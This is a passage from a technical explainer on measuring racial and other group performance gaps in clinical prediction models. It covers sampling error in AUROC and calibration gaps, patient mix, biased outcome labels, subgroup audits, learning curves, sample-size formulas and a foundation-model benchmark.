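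Here A is the true AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ is the number without it. Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome scores higher than two random patients without it. Q₁ and Q₂ depend on the shape of the score distribution, but Hanley and McNeil found that it has little effect on the standard error. They suggested using Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

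Suppose that a model has a true AUROC of 0.75 for both Black and White patients, and that 2% of each group have the outcome. The test set has 1,000 Black patients and 10,000 White patients. Q₁ is then 0.6 and Q₂ is about 0.643. For the Black patients, 20 with the outcome and 980 without it, the standard error is

√[(0.19 + 0.71 + 78.67) ÷ 19,600] ≈ 0.064

The standard error is about 0.020 for the White patients, of whom 200 had the outcome and 9,800 did not. The standard error of the difference is √(0.064² + 0.020²), or about 0.067. A normally distributed error is on average 0.8 standard errors away from zero, so the expected absolute size of the measured gap is about 0.05, even though the true gap is zero. The measured gap has a 45% chance of exceeding 0.05 and a 13% chance of exceeding 0.10.

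Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 Black patients with the outcome, so adding thousands of Black patients without the outcome would barely reduce it. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, even with a lenient one-sided test, a study needs 565 patients with the outcome and 565 without it in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80.

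Reporting the largest of several gaps inflates the figure further, because each extra comparison can produce a large difference by chance. Suppose the test set also includes 1,000 patients from a third group, again with a true AUROC of 0.75, and researchers compare each group with everyone else, as in the Columbia benchmark. The expected largest gap rises from about 0.05 to about 0.075.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects all the common ways of summarising differences between groups. If a model's true performance is equal, the errors in a signed difference average out to zero, but those in an absolute difference cannot, because it is never negative. For the variance between groups, the bias has a simple form:

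expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

One can therefore subtract the average squared standard error. With two groups, this means subtracting both squared standard errors from the squared gap. In the example, a measured gap of 0.05 gives 0.0025 − 0.0045, which is negative, so the best estimate of the true difference is zero.

Confidence intervals can still suggest a gap between groups when none exists. A common method, the bootstrap, redraws patients at random from the test set many times and recalculates the result each time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups for which a model was equally accurate. In 1,000 simulations, the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the variance in accuracy between groups never included the true value of zero. Subtracting the squared standard errors once did not help, because redrawing the patients adds a second source of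 noise. After they corrected for both sources, the intervals included zero in more than 99% of simulations.

ECE is biased upward even within a single group, because it adds up absolute differences between predicted and observed risk, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a model is perfectly calibrated and patients' true risks are around 20%, the observed event rate in a bin of 100 patients will typically differ from the predicted risk by about 3 percentage points, compared with 1 point in a bin of 1,000. With ten equal-sized bins, the ECE would be about 0.03 for 1,000 Black patients and 0.01 for 10,000 White patients, so the model would seem three times as badly calibrated for Black patients.

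*Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) gives an early medical example of a calibration gap that depended on the size of the test groups. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise malignant skin lesions in a set of Brazilian photographs that included about 20 times as many cases with light skin as with dark skin. The network discriminated about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures looked worse for dark skin. This difference disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

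Shrinking a test group also makes real differences harder to detect, so this result alone did not prove that the gap was spurious. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore generated perfectly calibrated artificial scores and found that the ECE still rose when they used only 10% of the data. The effect faded for badly calibrated scores. The bias is therefore most misleading for models that are already well calibrated, including those that developers have just recalibrated.

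A test can also miss a real gap when a group is small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment with a planted gap of 0.15. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when the affected group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

### A more varied group is easier to rank

Suppose a model gives every patient their true risk. In one group, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 30%. In another, half have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 38%. The average risk is 20% in both groups, but the AUROC is 0.66 in the first and 0.78 in the second. Patients in the second group are easier to rank because their risks are further apart.

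In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues examined several ways groups can differ, such as in their characteristics or outcome rates. In each case, even the best possible model, trained on unlimited, representative data, may perform better for some groups than others. They therefore argue that unequal performance is unreliable evidence of unfairness when the groups' health really differs.

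The clearest clinical example comes from Michigan. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a logistic regression that predicts which surgical patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after leaving hospital. The data covered 24,040 patients, including 21,482 White and 1,175 Black patients, and the researchers tested the model on the later operations. The AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.97) and 0.86 for White patients (0.85 to 0.88), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

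This surprised the researchers, who had expected worse predictions for Black patients because they made up less than 5% of the data. They tried a second model, which predicts the same kind of long-term opioid use in patients who had not been taking opioids before surgery. The AUROC was 0.71 for Black patients (0.59 to 0.82) and 0.59 for White patients (0.55 to 0.62). This gap was larger, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.075).

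Black patients varied more in characteristics that affect risk, such as their pain scores and their scores for other illnesses. The researchers therefore matched each Black patient in the test set with the one or two most similar White patients, based on gender and all the predictors in both models, but not the outcome. The first model's AUROC for White patients rose from 0.86 to 0.88 (0.83 to 0.94) with one match per Black patient and to 0.89 (0.86 to 0.93) with two. The AUROC for Black patients stayed at about 0.93, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

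The loss of significance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because matching discards most of the White patients and so widens the margin of error. Judging by the published intervals, even an unchanged gap would have narrowly missed significance with one match per patient. With two, it would probably have remained significant, so the smaller gap does help explain the loss of significance there, but chance could also explain the rise from 0.86 to 0.89. Other results support the researchers' explanation. The predicted risks of the matched White patients were spread more like those of the Black patients, and the gap also shrank when the researchers retrained the models on matched patients.

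If the match is good, a smaller gap suggests that recorded differences between the patients account for part of the original gap. It doesn't show why those differences exist. The Michigan researchers suspect "upstream bias", meaning unequal care or flawed data that predate the model. They acknowledge that their results are only consistent with this, and that unrecorded differences or errors in the outcome could also have contributed. Black patients who have surgery at a large academic hospital and join a research collection may differ from other Black patients.

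Matching can even hide a data problem. If records are less complete for people from areas with less schooling, matching on local schooling will select White patients whose records are also incomplete. The gap will then shrink without the records getting any better.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a related check that keeps all the patients. They give more weight to patients whose characteristics are common in the group of interest, until the whole population has the same mix of characteristics as that group. If the model performs equally well in the weighted population and in the group, the mix can explain the gap. They tried this on US census survey data, where racial and ethnic groups also differ in characteristics such as age and education. The mix explained much of the gap between groups when the model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

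A serious limitation of this check is that weighting can make a gap look like the result of patient mix even when a better model could reduce it. Suppose a model ignores race and predicts badly for patients with kidney disease because its training data included few of them. It can make the same mistakes for similar people of every race, but if kidney disease is more common among Black patients, those mistakes will affect them more often.

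### When the recorded outcome is wrong

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The algorithm predicted patients' costs, and its predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. Health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year in the United States, according to an estimate from 2019.

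Such a model can still understate Black patients' illness. Suppose care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for White patients but $1,500 for Black patients, because they find it harder to get appointments. A model that predicts every cost perfectly would give a score of $6,000 to both a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. If the programme admits everyone with a score of at least $6,000, Black patients need four conditions to get in, while White patients need three.

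In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in synthetic data that Obermeyer's team generated from the original records and released publicly. The data cover 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them for Black patients. Modenesi and colleagues converted the algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions compared with an actual 1.36. But the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients' (0.47 to 0.82).

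Two models of the same type used the same inputs, but one was trained to predict cost and the other to predict the number of conditions. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.47 conditions larger in the cost model (0.35 to 0.58) than in the conditions model, where it was 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25). The models differed only in their labels, so the choice of label accounts for most of the cost model's gap. These figures describe the synthetic data, not the original patients, but the gap is in the same direction as in the 2019 finding.

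The model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's (0.64 to 0.82), while the model trained on conditions showed no such gap. A flawed label can therefore understate one group's needs and overstate another's.

Medical measurements can be flawed too. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Sjoding and colleagues found that they missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients (cited in Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026, *KAISEN*). If a hospital used oximeter readings to define the outcome, a model could match the readings well in both groups and still miss more Black patients with low oxygen.

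### Errors that cancel out in the average

Even with the right outcome, a model can have the correct average risk for a group but be wrong for many patients in it. Modenesi and colleagues designed an audit to find such errors by dividing patients into "pockets", sets with similar characteristics that predict the outcome.

The researchers train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Each tree sorts patients into small sets called leaves, and two patients count as similar if many trees put them in the same leaf. A clustering program then groups similar patients into pockets. The forest can obscure an error that varies with one strong predictor, so the researchers also make a second set of pockets, weighting each characteristic using a simple regression. Neither method uses race or the errors of the model under audit.

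The researchers then fix the pockets and assign a separate sample of patients to them. In each pocket, they calculate:

local error = average of (predicted outcome − actual outcome)

local gap = local error for Black patients − local error for White patients

The confidence intervals are wide enough to account for testing many subsets of patients at once. A subset is not tested if it has fewer than 100 patients in any group being compared, or too few expected outcomes.

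In simulations with a planted gap between two groups, the audit located the affected patients better than every alternative way of grouping them in 15 of 17 scenarios. When the planted error affected everyone in one set of patients, the audit did better than every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. It did worse when the error followed a characteristic unrelated to the outcome, because it doesn't use such characteristics to form its pockets of patients. The false alarm rate was mostly about 5% or lower, but rose to 9% for local errors when patients were clustered, as they are in hospitals.

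In the care-management data, the forest produced five pockets, and the algorithm's score was wrong on average in all of them. It underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a pocket of patients with hypertension and many earlier diagnoses, which held a third of the patient-years. It overestimated illness by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions in the other four, so the errors cancelled out almost exactly in the overall average.

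The pockets also help to explain the gap of 0.65 conditions between Black and White patients. The score was too low for everyone in the hypertension pocket, which held 49% of the Black patient-years and 33% of the White ones. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients' (0.31 to 0.92). On a rough calculation, the uneven distribution of patients accounts for only about 0.2 of the overall gap, and most of the rest comes from differences within pockets. Correcting the score for all patients in the hypertension pocket would therefore leave much of the gap.

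Modenesi and colleagues also audited APACHE IVa, a widely used score for the risk of death in intensive care. It predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did. Much of the error came from a low-risk group that made up half of the stays, where the score predicted 5.4% would die and 2.4% did. In a moderate-risk group, the score was almost right, predicting 5.7% when 5.4% died. Lowering every score by the same proportion would therefore make the moderate-risk predictions too low. The researchers added this analysis after looking at the test data, so it is exploratory, but the low-risk result also passed a stricter test.

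The comparison by race in intensive care was much less informative because, even with more than 20,000 stays, only two pockets had enough Black patients to compare with White patients. The audit found no gap in either, but it could have missed larger gaps in smaller pockets.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a similar approach with a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Accuracy was 0.83 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, but it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups that a clustering program found. The range is wide partly because the program used the model's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model classified almost every image as positive. Grouping patients by what predicts the outcome, as Modenesi and colleagues do, avoids this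 problem.

### How to tell the causes apart

A simple way to check whether a gap could be due to chance is to shuffle the race labels at random many times, recalculate the gap each time and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. The shuffled groups keep their original sizes, so the test also accounts for the upward bias in expected calibration error (ECE) and in the largest of several gaps. For differences in error rates, Roy and colleagues shuffle labels only among patients with the same outcome, so that differences in outcome rates between groups don't distort the test.

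A gap that fails this test may still be real. If its confidence interval includes both zero and values large enough to harm patients, researchers can't tell from the data whether a real gap exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting such gaps as unresolved, along with the group sizes and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Researchers can then collect more data, merge small groups, or examine how the model works and how its predictions are turned into decisions.

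Comparing similar patients can test whether a gap comes from patient mix. Comparing patients of the same age, for instance, would test whether age explains the gap in missed cases that Teeple and colleagues found in palliative care. The matched comparison by Ihenetu and colleagues shows that sex, age and local deprivation do not explain why the London hypertension model flagged so many more Black people.

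A different mix of patients can change a group's AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct. Poor calibration in one group, however, points to a problem with the model or the data. Good calibration doesn't rule out such a problem, because a model that gave every Black patient the average risk for Black patients would have the right average but could not rank them by risk.

Detecting a biased outcome requires a second measure of illness that depends less on access to care. Counts of chronic conditions revealed the problem with costs, but they can also miss undiagnosed conditions in patients who rarely see a doctor. Laboratory results have a similar weakness if doctors order fewer tests for one group.

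Automated tools can help with these checks, but they may fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built one to distinguish gaps caused by inputs that stand in for group membership from gaps caused by errors in the outcome labels. In synthetic data with known causes, it was right in all 144 cases when they specified the correct inputs to examine. When they specified the wrong inputs, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and nothing in its output indicated the failure.

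## Why might a smaller training set hurt one group more than another?

With fewer training records, a model's weights depend more on which patients happened to be in the sample. If Black patients make up a tenth of the records and the model has to learn something specific to them, its predictions should worsen faster for them than for White patients as the training set shrinks. But if much of what the model learns applies to both groups, the gap may not widen. It can also narrow, sometimes only because the model has become nearly useless for both groups.

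### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap in prediction error between two groups into differences in noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction, because the outcome is partly chance. Bias and variance describe what would happen if the same type of model were trained many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. Bias is the error of the average prediction for a patient compared with the best possible one. Variance is how much the individual predictions for that patient scatter around their average.

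Suppose a patient's true risk is 30% and four such models predict 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. In squared error, the measure behind the Brier score, the parts are:

- noise: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- bias: (0.25 − 0.30)² = 0.0025, because the average prediction is 25%
- variance: the average squared distance of the four predictions from 25%, which is 0.0125

They add up to 0.225, the Brier score that one would expect for this patient. Averaging each part over the patients in a group gives the gap:

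gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

The same split works for false positive and false negative rates. But where the typical prediction is wrong, scatter among the models reduces the error rate, because some of them are right by chance.

More records of the same kind reduce the variance, because the peculiarities of a sample matter less as it grows. They don't affect noise, which depends on what the records contain. A new blood test might reduce it. Nor do they usually cure bias, since a model that can draw only straight lines will never fit a U-shaped relationship. (This is a slight simplification. Developers often restrain a model more heavily when data are scarce, which adds bias that larger samples would remove.)

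In the invented example at the start, the Brier score was worse for Black patients even when the scores were perfectly calibrated. That gap is entirely noise, so adding records cannot close it if the hospital knows nothing else about these patients. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when noise differs between groups, errors can be equal only if the model gets new information about patients or if its bias or variance increases.

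Researchers can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data, but noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many predictors. So Chen and colleagues also measured how errors changed with the number of training records. In census data on income, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Chen and colleagues estimated that a gap of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data.

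They also predicted deaths in the Boston intensive-care records from doctors' and nurses' notes, and some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed with more data. But a shortage of records cannot explain how the groups' errors ranked, because Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five groups despite making up only 3.4% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients.

### A learning curve for each group

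A learning curve shows performance against the number of training records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed this curve for the error in a group g:

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. The floor, δ, is the noise and bias that remain with unlimited data.

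The two terms arise, for example, in a linear model where every predictor has the same effect in Black and White patients but each group has its own baseline. Only Black patients' records help to estimate the baseline for Black patients, while all records help to estimate the shared effects. Rolf and colleagues show that, for a group with n_g of the n records, estimating the baseline adds an error proportional to 1/n_g, and estimating d shared effects adds one roughly proportional to d/n. With 20 predictors and 1,000 records, 100 of them from Black patients, the baseline adds 0.01 for Black patients and 0.001 for White patients, while the shared effects add about 0.02 for both (in units of the noise).

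The gap grows fastest if nothing carries over between groups. Suppose that the floor is 0.10 for everyone and that

error = 0.10 + 2 ÷ √(the group's own records)

If 10% of patients are Black and 90% are White, a training set of 100,000 contains 10,000 Black patients. The model's error is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 for Black patients and about 0.107 for White patients, a gap of 0.013. A training set of 1,000 contains only 100 Black patients. The error is then 0.30 for Black patients and 0.167 for White patients, a gap of 0.133. The gap is ten times as large, although the share of Black patients is the same.

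Two groups of equal size would have no gap at any point on this curve. So if gaps depend on the number of records per group, cutting the training set should widen gaps between Black and White patients much more than gaps between men and women.

The curve cannot hold for very small samples. With 100 records, ten of them from Black patients, it gives an error of 0.73 for Black patients, which is worse than tossing a coin. Rolf and colleagues assume that the curve applies only above a minimum number of records per group. The smallest training sets in the Columbia benchmark, with 100 labelled records, may well fall below that minimum.

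Rolf and colleagues tested their formula on images of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. None of these tests compared racial groups. The fitted curves followed the general trends, but the relative size of the terms varied. For the animals and vehicles, almost only the group's own records mattered. For skin lesions, records from older patients helped with patients under 55, but records from the younger patients helped little with the older ones. In the three datasets without images, the term for all records was larger and shrank faster than the term for the group's own. Structured health records are probably more like those three than like photographs, which would favour a mostly shared curve, but this is an extrapolation.

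The fitted constants are also unreliable, because many combinations fit the same data about equally well. Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to estimate the best mix of two genres for a new training set of 40,000. Across ten different starting samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. A hospital that used such a curve to decide how many Black patients to recruit could get a very misleading answer.

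### Does a group's share of the records matter?

If predictions were worse for Black patients only because the training set had fewer of their records, training on equal numbers of Black and White patients would remove the gap. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, using data from 52,499 surgical patients in St Louis, of whom 10,207 were Black and 39,838 White. They predicted death within 30 days and acute kidney injury. They expected a shortage of records to do the most harm in flexible models, which have more to learn from the data. In simple models, they expected more of the harm to come from applying White patients' patterns to Black patients.

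Cutting the number of White patients to match the number of Black patients did not remove the differences in error rates, and made several of them worse. This suggests that group size is not the main cause, but the evidence is not strong, because the racial differences were modest to begin with, with no meaningful difference for kidney injury, and balancing the groups discarded more than half of the data. The performance of logistic regression varied most, although it was the simplest model.

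Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took models already trained on a random sample of patients or texts and trained them further on eleven datasets of the same size that differed only in one group's share, from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the additional training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its additional training had included none from that source.

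Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data: that the group had been rare in the original data, that the original model had performed badly on it, or that its outcome was unusually rare or common. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but adding more images of them did not improve their predictions.

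Alloula and colleagues propose that the mix of Black and White patients in the training set matters when a model represents the two groups differently. A pre-trained model converts each record into a list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer turns those numbers into a prediction. If Black and White patients with the same outcome have similar representations, a final layer trained mostly on White patients should work for Black patients too. They prove a version of this, showing that when the representations overlap almost completely, retraining the final layer on a different mix cannot change one group's accuracy much without changing the other's in the same way. In their experiments, the mix had more effect on groups with more distinct representations.

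The proof is relevant to linear probing, in which researchers leave a foundation model unchanged and fit a logistic regression to its outputs. If those outputs don't separate Black patients from White patients, having few labelled records from Black patients may matter little. But the foundation models in these experiments were pretrained on records from both groups, so the results don't show that researchers can leave out a group's records altogether.

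### How the gap can stay flat, narrow or reverse

Shared learning makes the worked example much less dramatic. Suppose that most of the avoidable error depends on the total number of records:

error = 0.10 + 0.4 ÷ √(the group's own records) + 1.6 ÷ √(all records)

With 1,000 records, the gap is now 0.027 instead of 0.133. If the group's own term were zero, the gap would be zero at every training-set size, no matter how bad the predictions became.

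If the two groups have different error floors, the gap between them can narrow and then widen as the training set shrinks. For example, if we keep the original curve but give White patients a floor of 0.15, perhaps because they are older and their outcomes are harder to predict, their error is 0.037 larger than Black patients' with 100,000 records. As the training set shrinks, the error for Black patients rises faster and catches up at about 7,000 records. Below that, Black patients have the larger error, by 0.083 with 1,000 records. An absolute gap would fall to zero and rise again without showing that the group with the larger error had changed.

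AUROC adds a further complication, because a model that has learned nothing has an AUROC of 0.5 in every group. Suppose both groups would reach 0.85 with unlimited data, and

AUROC = 0.5 + 0.35 × own records ÷ (own records + 500)

The gap in AUROC between Black and White patients is 0.015 with 100,000 training records and peaks at about 0.175 with 1,700. With 100 records it is only 0.05, because the model does little better than chance for either group, with an AUROC of 0.51 for Black patients and 0.55 for White patients. Judged by the gap alone, the model would seem fairer with 100 records than with 1,700.

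| Assumption | Gap with 1,000 records | With 10,000 | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a group's own records help | 0.133 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Most learning is shared | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| White patients have a higher floor | 0.083 (Black patients worse) | 0.008 (White patients worse) | 0.037 (White patients worse) |
| AUROC, falling towards 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.098 | 0.015 |

These curves show averages over many training samples, and a single model's results may differ greatly from the average. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish several sources of randomness. A larger training set reduces the differences between models trained on different samples. It doesn't fully remove the randomness built into some fitting methods, such as the random starting weights of a neural network, and it doesn't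 reduce chance variation in a separate test set. A small training set can therefore produce a large gap between groups, in either direction, even when the average gap is zero. Researchers need to train several models at each size to distinguish a trend from chance.

### Overfitting and calibration

Small training sets also worsen calibration by causing overfitting. The fitting program chooses the weights that best match the training patients, including chance patterns that new patients don't share. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, explain that an overfitted model's predictions are too extreme, which gives a calibration slope below 1. According to Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, a slope below 0.85 can indicate substantial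 overfitting.

Suppose a model has a calibration slope of 0.7 and is correct for patients with a predicted risk of 20%. Patients with a predicted risk of 50% then have a real risk of about 40%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have a real risk of about 8%. If Black patients have more of the high predictions, the model will tend to overestimate their average risk and underestimate that of White patients. This can happen even if the model does not use race and both groups have the same number of records.

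Stretching all the predictions by the same factor on the log-odds scale leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC doesn't capture this harm. Errors in the relative size of the weights do change the order, and also get worse with less data.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, also called penalisation or regularisation, which pulls extreme predictions towards the average. Shrinkage is most needed in small samples, but it is also least reliable there because the program has to estimate the right amount from the same limited data. If the model fits that sample very well by luck, the program will usually shrink the predictions too little.

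In the extreme case, too much shrinkage makes the model predict the overall outcome rate for every patient. Suppose 90% of patients are White with an outcome rate of 20%, and 10% are Black with a rate of 30%. Every patient then gets a predicted risk of 21%. The ECE is zero for all patients together, but 0.01 for White patients and 0.09 for Black patients. So a small training set can produce excellent overall calibration and a large calibration gap between the groups.

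### How many records are enough?

Riley, Ensor and colleagues give a formula for the number of training patients that keeps overfitting small in a logistic regression:

n = P ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]

P is the number of predictor weights. S is the shrinkage factor, the number by which one would multiply the fitted weights to undo the overfitting. The usual target is 0.9, which corresponds to an average calibration slope of about 0.9 in new patients. R² is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors improve the model's fit. Its maximum is below 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, and is 0.71 if 30% of patients have the outcome.

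With 20 predictors, a target of 0.9 and an R² of 0.1, the calculation is

n = 20 ÷ [−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.9)] = 20 ÷ 0.01178 ≈ 1,698

Under an older rule of thumb, a training set needs ten patients with the outcome per predictor. At an outcome rate of 30%, a model with 20 predictors would need only 667 patients.

Suppose a hospital wants a separate model for Black patients, who are 10% of its patients, with the same number of predictors and the same R². It needs data from 1,698 Black patients, which means about 17,000 patients in all. White patients are the other 90%, so the hospital would have enough of them for their own model with only about 1,900 patients in all. With a total between 1,900 and 17,000, it has enough data for a model for White patients but not for one for Black patients.

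With 1,000 records, solving the formula for S gives an expected slope of about 0.83 for a model trained on the 900 White patients and below 0.4 for one trained on the 100 Black patients. A lower slope means more overfitting. The second figure is very rough because the formula relies on large-sample approximations. With 100,000 records, both slopes are above 0.98. A shared model avoids most of this difference because it estimates its weights from all the patients together.

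Pavlou and colleagues report that the formula also substantially underestimates the number of patients needed when a model discriminates well, with an AUROC of 0.8 or more. It targets only the average calibration slope, so two hospitals that each collect the recommended number may get quite different slopes, particularly with few predictors. Pavlou and colleagues prefer to choose a size that gives, for example, an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

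For a model that uses the whole health record, with 5,000 predictors and the same R² of 0.1, the formula would give about 425,000 patients. Developers use fewer because they rely on shrinkage, but its reliability is doubtful in small samples. Riley, Ensor and colleagues cite simulations in which flexible machine-learning methods needed more than ten times as many outcomes per predictor as logistic regression.

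### Precision for individual patients

A model can have a good calibration slope overall and still give unreliable predictions for patients of an unusual type. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) expresses the reliability of a prediction as the number of similar patients on which it is effectively based. In data on 1,214 heart-attack patients, only 28 had arrived at hospital in shock. A model that predicted death from age and shock had an effective sample size of between 22 and 56 for those patients. Without shock as a predictor, it was much larger, because the model treated them like other patients of the same age. That made the predictions more stable but possibly further from the truth.

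Race as a predictor works in the same way. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues show how to check before training whether a model will be precise enough for each group. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose the core predictors, including any that matter for fairness.
2. Find or simulate data showing how those predictors occur together in the population.
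3. Write down a plausible model linking the predictors to the outcome, for instance from an earlier study.
4. Calculate how much information an average patient provides about the model's weights.
5. Work out the uncertainty in each patient's predicted risk for a given number of training patients.

The last step uses the formula

variance of the predicted log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ ÷ n

where x is the list of the patient's predictor values and I is the information per patient from step 4, a table with a row and a column for each weight. The top of the fraction is larger for patients with rare combinations of values. Dividing by n means that quadrupling the training set roughly halves the width of the interval around a prediction.

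Riley, Collins and colleagues applied this to acute kidney injury, using 20,413 intensive-care patients from the same Boston hospital, 72% of them White and 8% Black. With nine predictors and no information on ethnicity, the standard criteria required 511 training patients. At that size, the predictions were about equally precise across ethnic groups. For example, the 95% interval around a patient's risk had an average width of 0.17 for both White and Asian patients.

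Adding ethnicity raised the minimum to 795 patients and made precision unequal across groups. The uncertainty intervals had an average width of 0.13 for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. The average chance that a patient's estimated risk would fall on the wrong side of a 10% treatment threshold was 10% for White patients, 13% for Black patients and 19% for Asian patients. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a rough calculation suggests that the training set would need about 2,700 patients to give Black patients the precision that White patients have at 795. With all 20,413 patients, the differences were much less worrying.

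Scarce data may not explain all of the difference in interval width. The researchers assumed that the other ethnic groups had higher risks than White patients, and intervals are wider around a risk of 30% than around one of 5%. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* warns that the approximation works best when neither the number of patients nor the number of outcomes is small. Only about 60 of the 795 patients would be Black, and perhaps 10 to 20 of those would have kidney injury, so the approximation is least reliable for the groups that fairness checks are meant to protect.

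Riley, Collins and colleagues (December 2025) extend the method to the time until an event, such as the return of breast cancer, and Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) extend it to continuous measurements. In all three papers, "fair" means that predictions are precise enough in every group, but a precise prediction can still be wrong if the recorded outcome is biased.

### The pattern each explanation predicts

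The table applies when the training set shrinks but the mix of patients and the test set stay the same. Several explanations can apply at once, so if the gap between groups stays the same as the training set shrinks, two effects may be cancelling each other out.

| Explanation | Expected change in the gap | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns about each group mainly from that group's own records | Widens, with the smaller group worse off | Little change between groups of equal size |
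| Most learning is shared | Changes little | Performance falls by similar amounts in every group |
| Noise or bias differs between groups | Part of it remains even with very large training sets; it may close and reopen in the other direction | The group with the worse result may change |
| Rankings approach chance | AUROC gap narrows at the smallest sizes | AUROC near 0.5 in every group |
| Overfitting | Calibration gap can widen even if the AUROC gap does not | Calibration slopes below 1 |
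| Heavy shrinkage | Calibration gap widens if outcome rates differ | Predictions bunched around the overall rate, with slopes above 1 |
| Luck in the training sample | Changes erratically | A different result when researchers retrain on another sample of the same size |

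## What happens to the gaps when the training set shrinks?

In the Columbia benchmark, models trained on fewer labelled records ranked patients less well and estimated their risks less accurately, but the average AUROC gap between patient groups hardly changed. That average combines gaps by race, sex and healthcare utilisation, so the gap between Black and White patients may still have changed. The foundation model with the smallest average gap was pretrained on a very large number of unlabelled records before it was trained on labelled ones. Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether such pretraining narrows racial gaps.

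### What the benchmark compares

*FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025; author order varies between versions) tested six foundation models and four conventional models on hospital records from Columbia and from the public Boston database. Eleven of the 14 tasks concern a disease, such as hypertension, type 2 diabetes, pancreatic cancer or schizophrenia. The other three are to predict death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days of discharge.

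The conventional models, or baselines, use a table with one row per patient. One version contains only age and event counts. The other adds summaries over different periods, such as the highest result of a blood test in the past year. The team fitted two models to each version, a logistic regression and one that combines many small decision trees.

A foundation model produces its own table through pretraining. It practises on patients' histories, which already contain the answers, so nobody has to label them. CEHR-BERT, for example, learns to fill in events that the program has hidden from a history, and CEHR-GPT learns to continue a history from its beginning. MOTOR, the best foundation model in the benchmark, learns to predict how long it will be until various future events. It divides the future into intervals and estimates a constant rate for each event within each interval:

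probability of the event by time t = 1 − exp(−sum over intervals of rate × time spent in the interval)

If the rate of a diagnosis is 0.1 per year in the first year and 0.2 in the second, the probability of receiving it within two years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded timings as probable as possible. Patients whose records stop early are still useful, because they had not received the diagnosis by then.

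After pretraining, the model can turn any history into a list of numbers, z₁ to z_k. The Columbia team then used linear probing, fitting a logistic regression to those numbers:

log-odds of the outcome = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_kz_k

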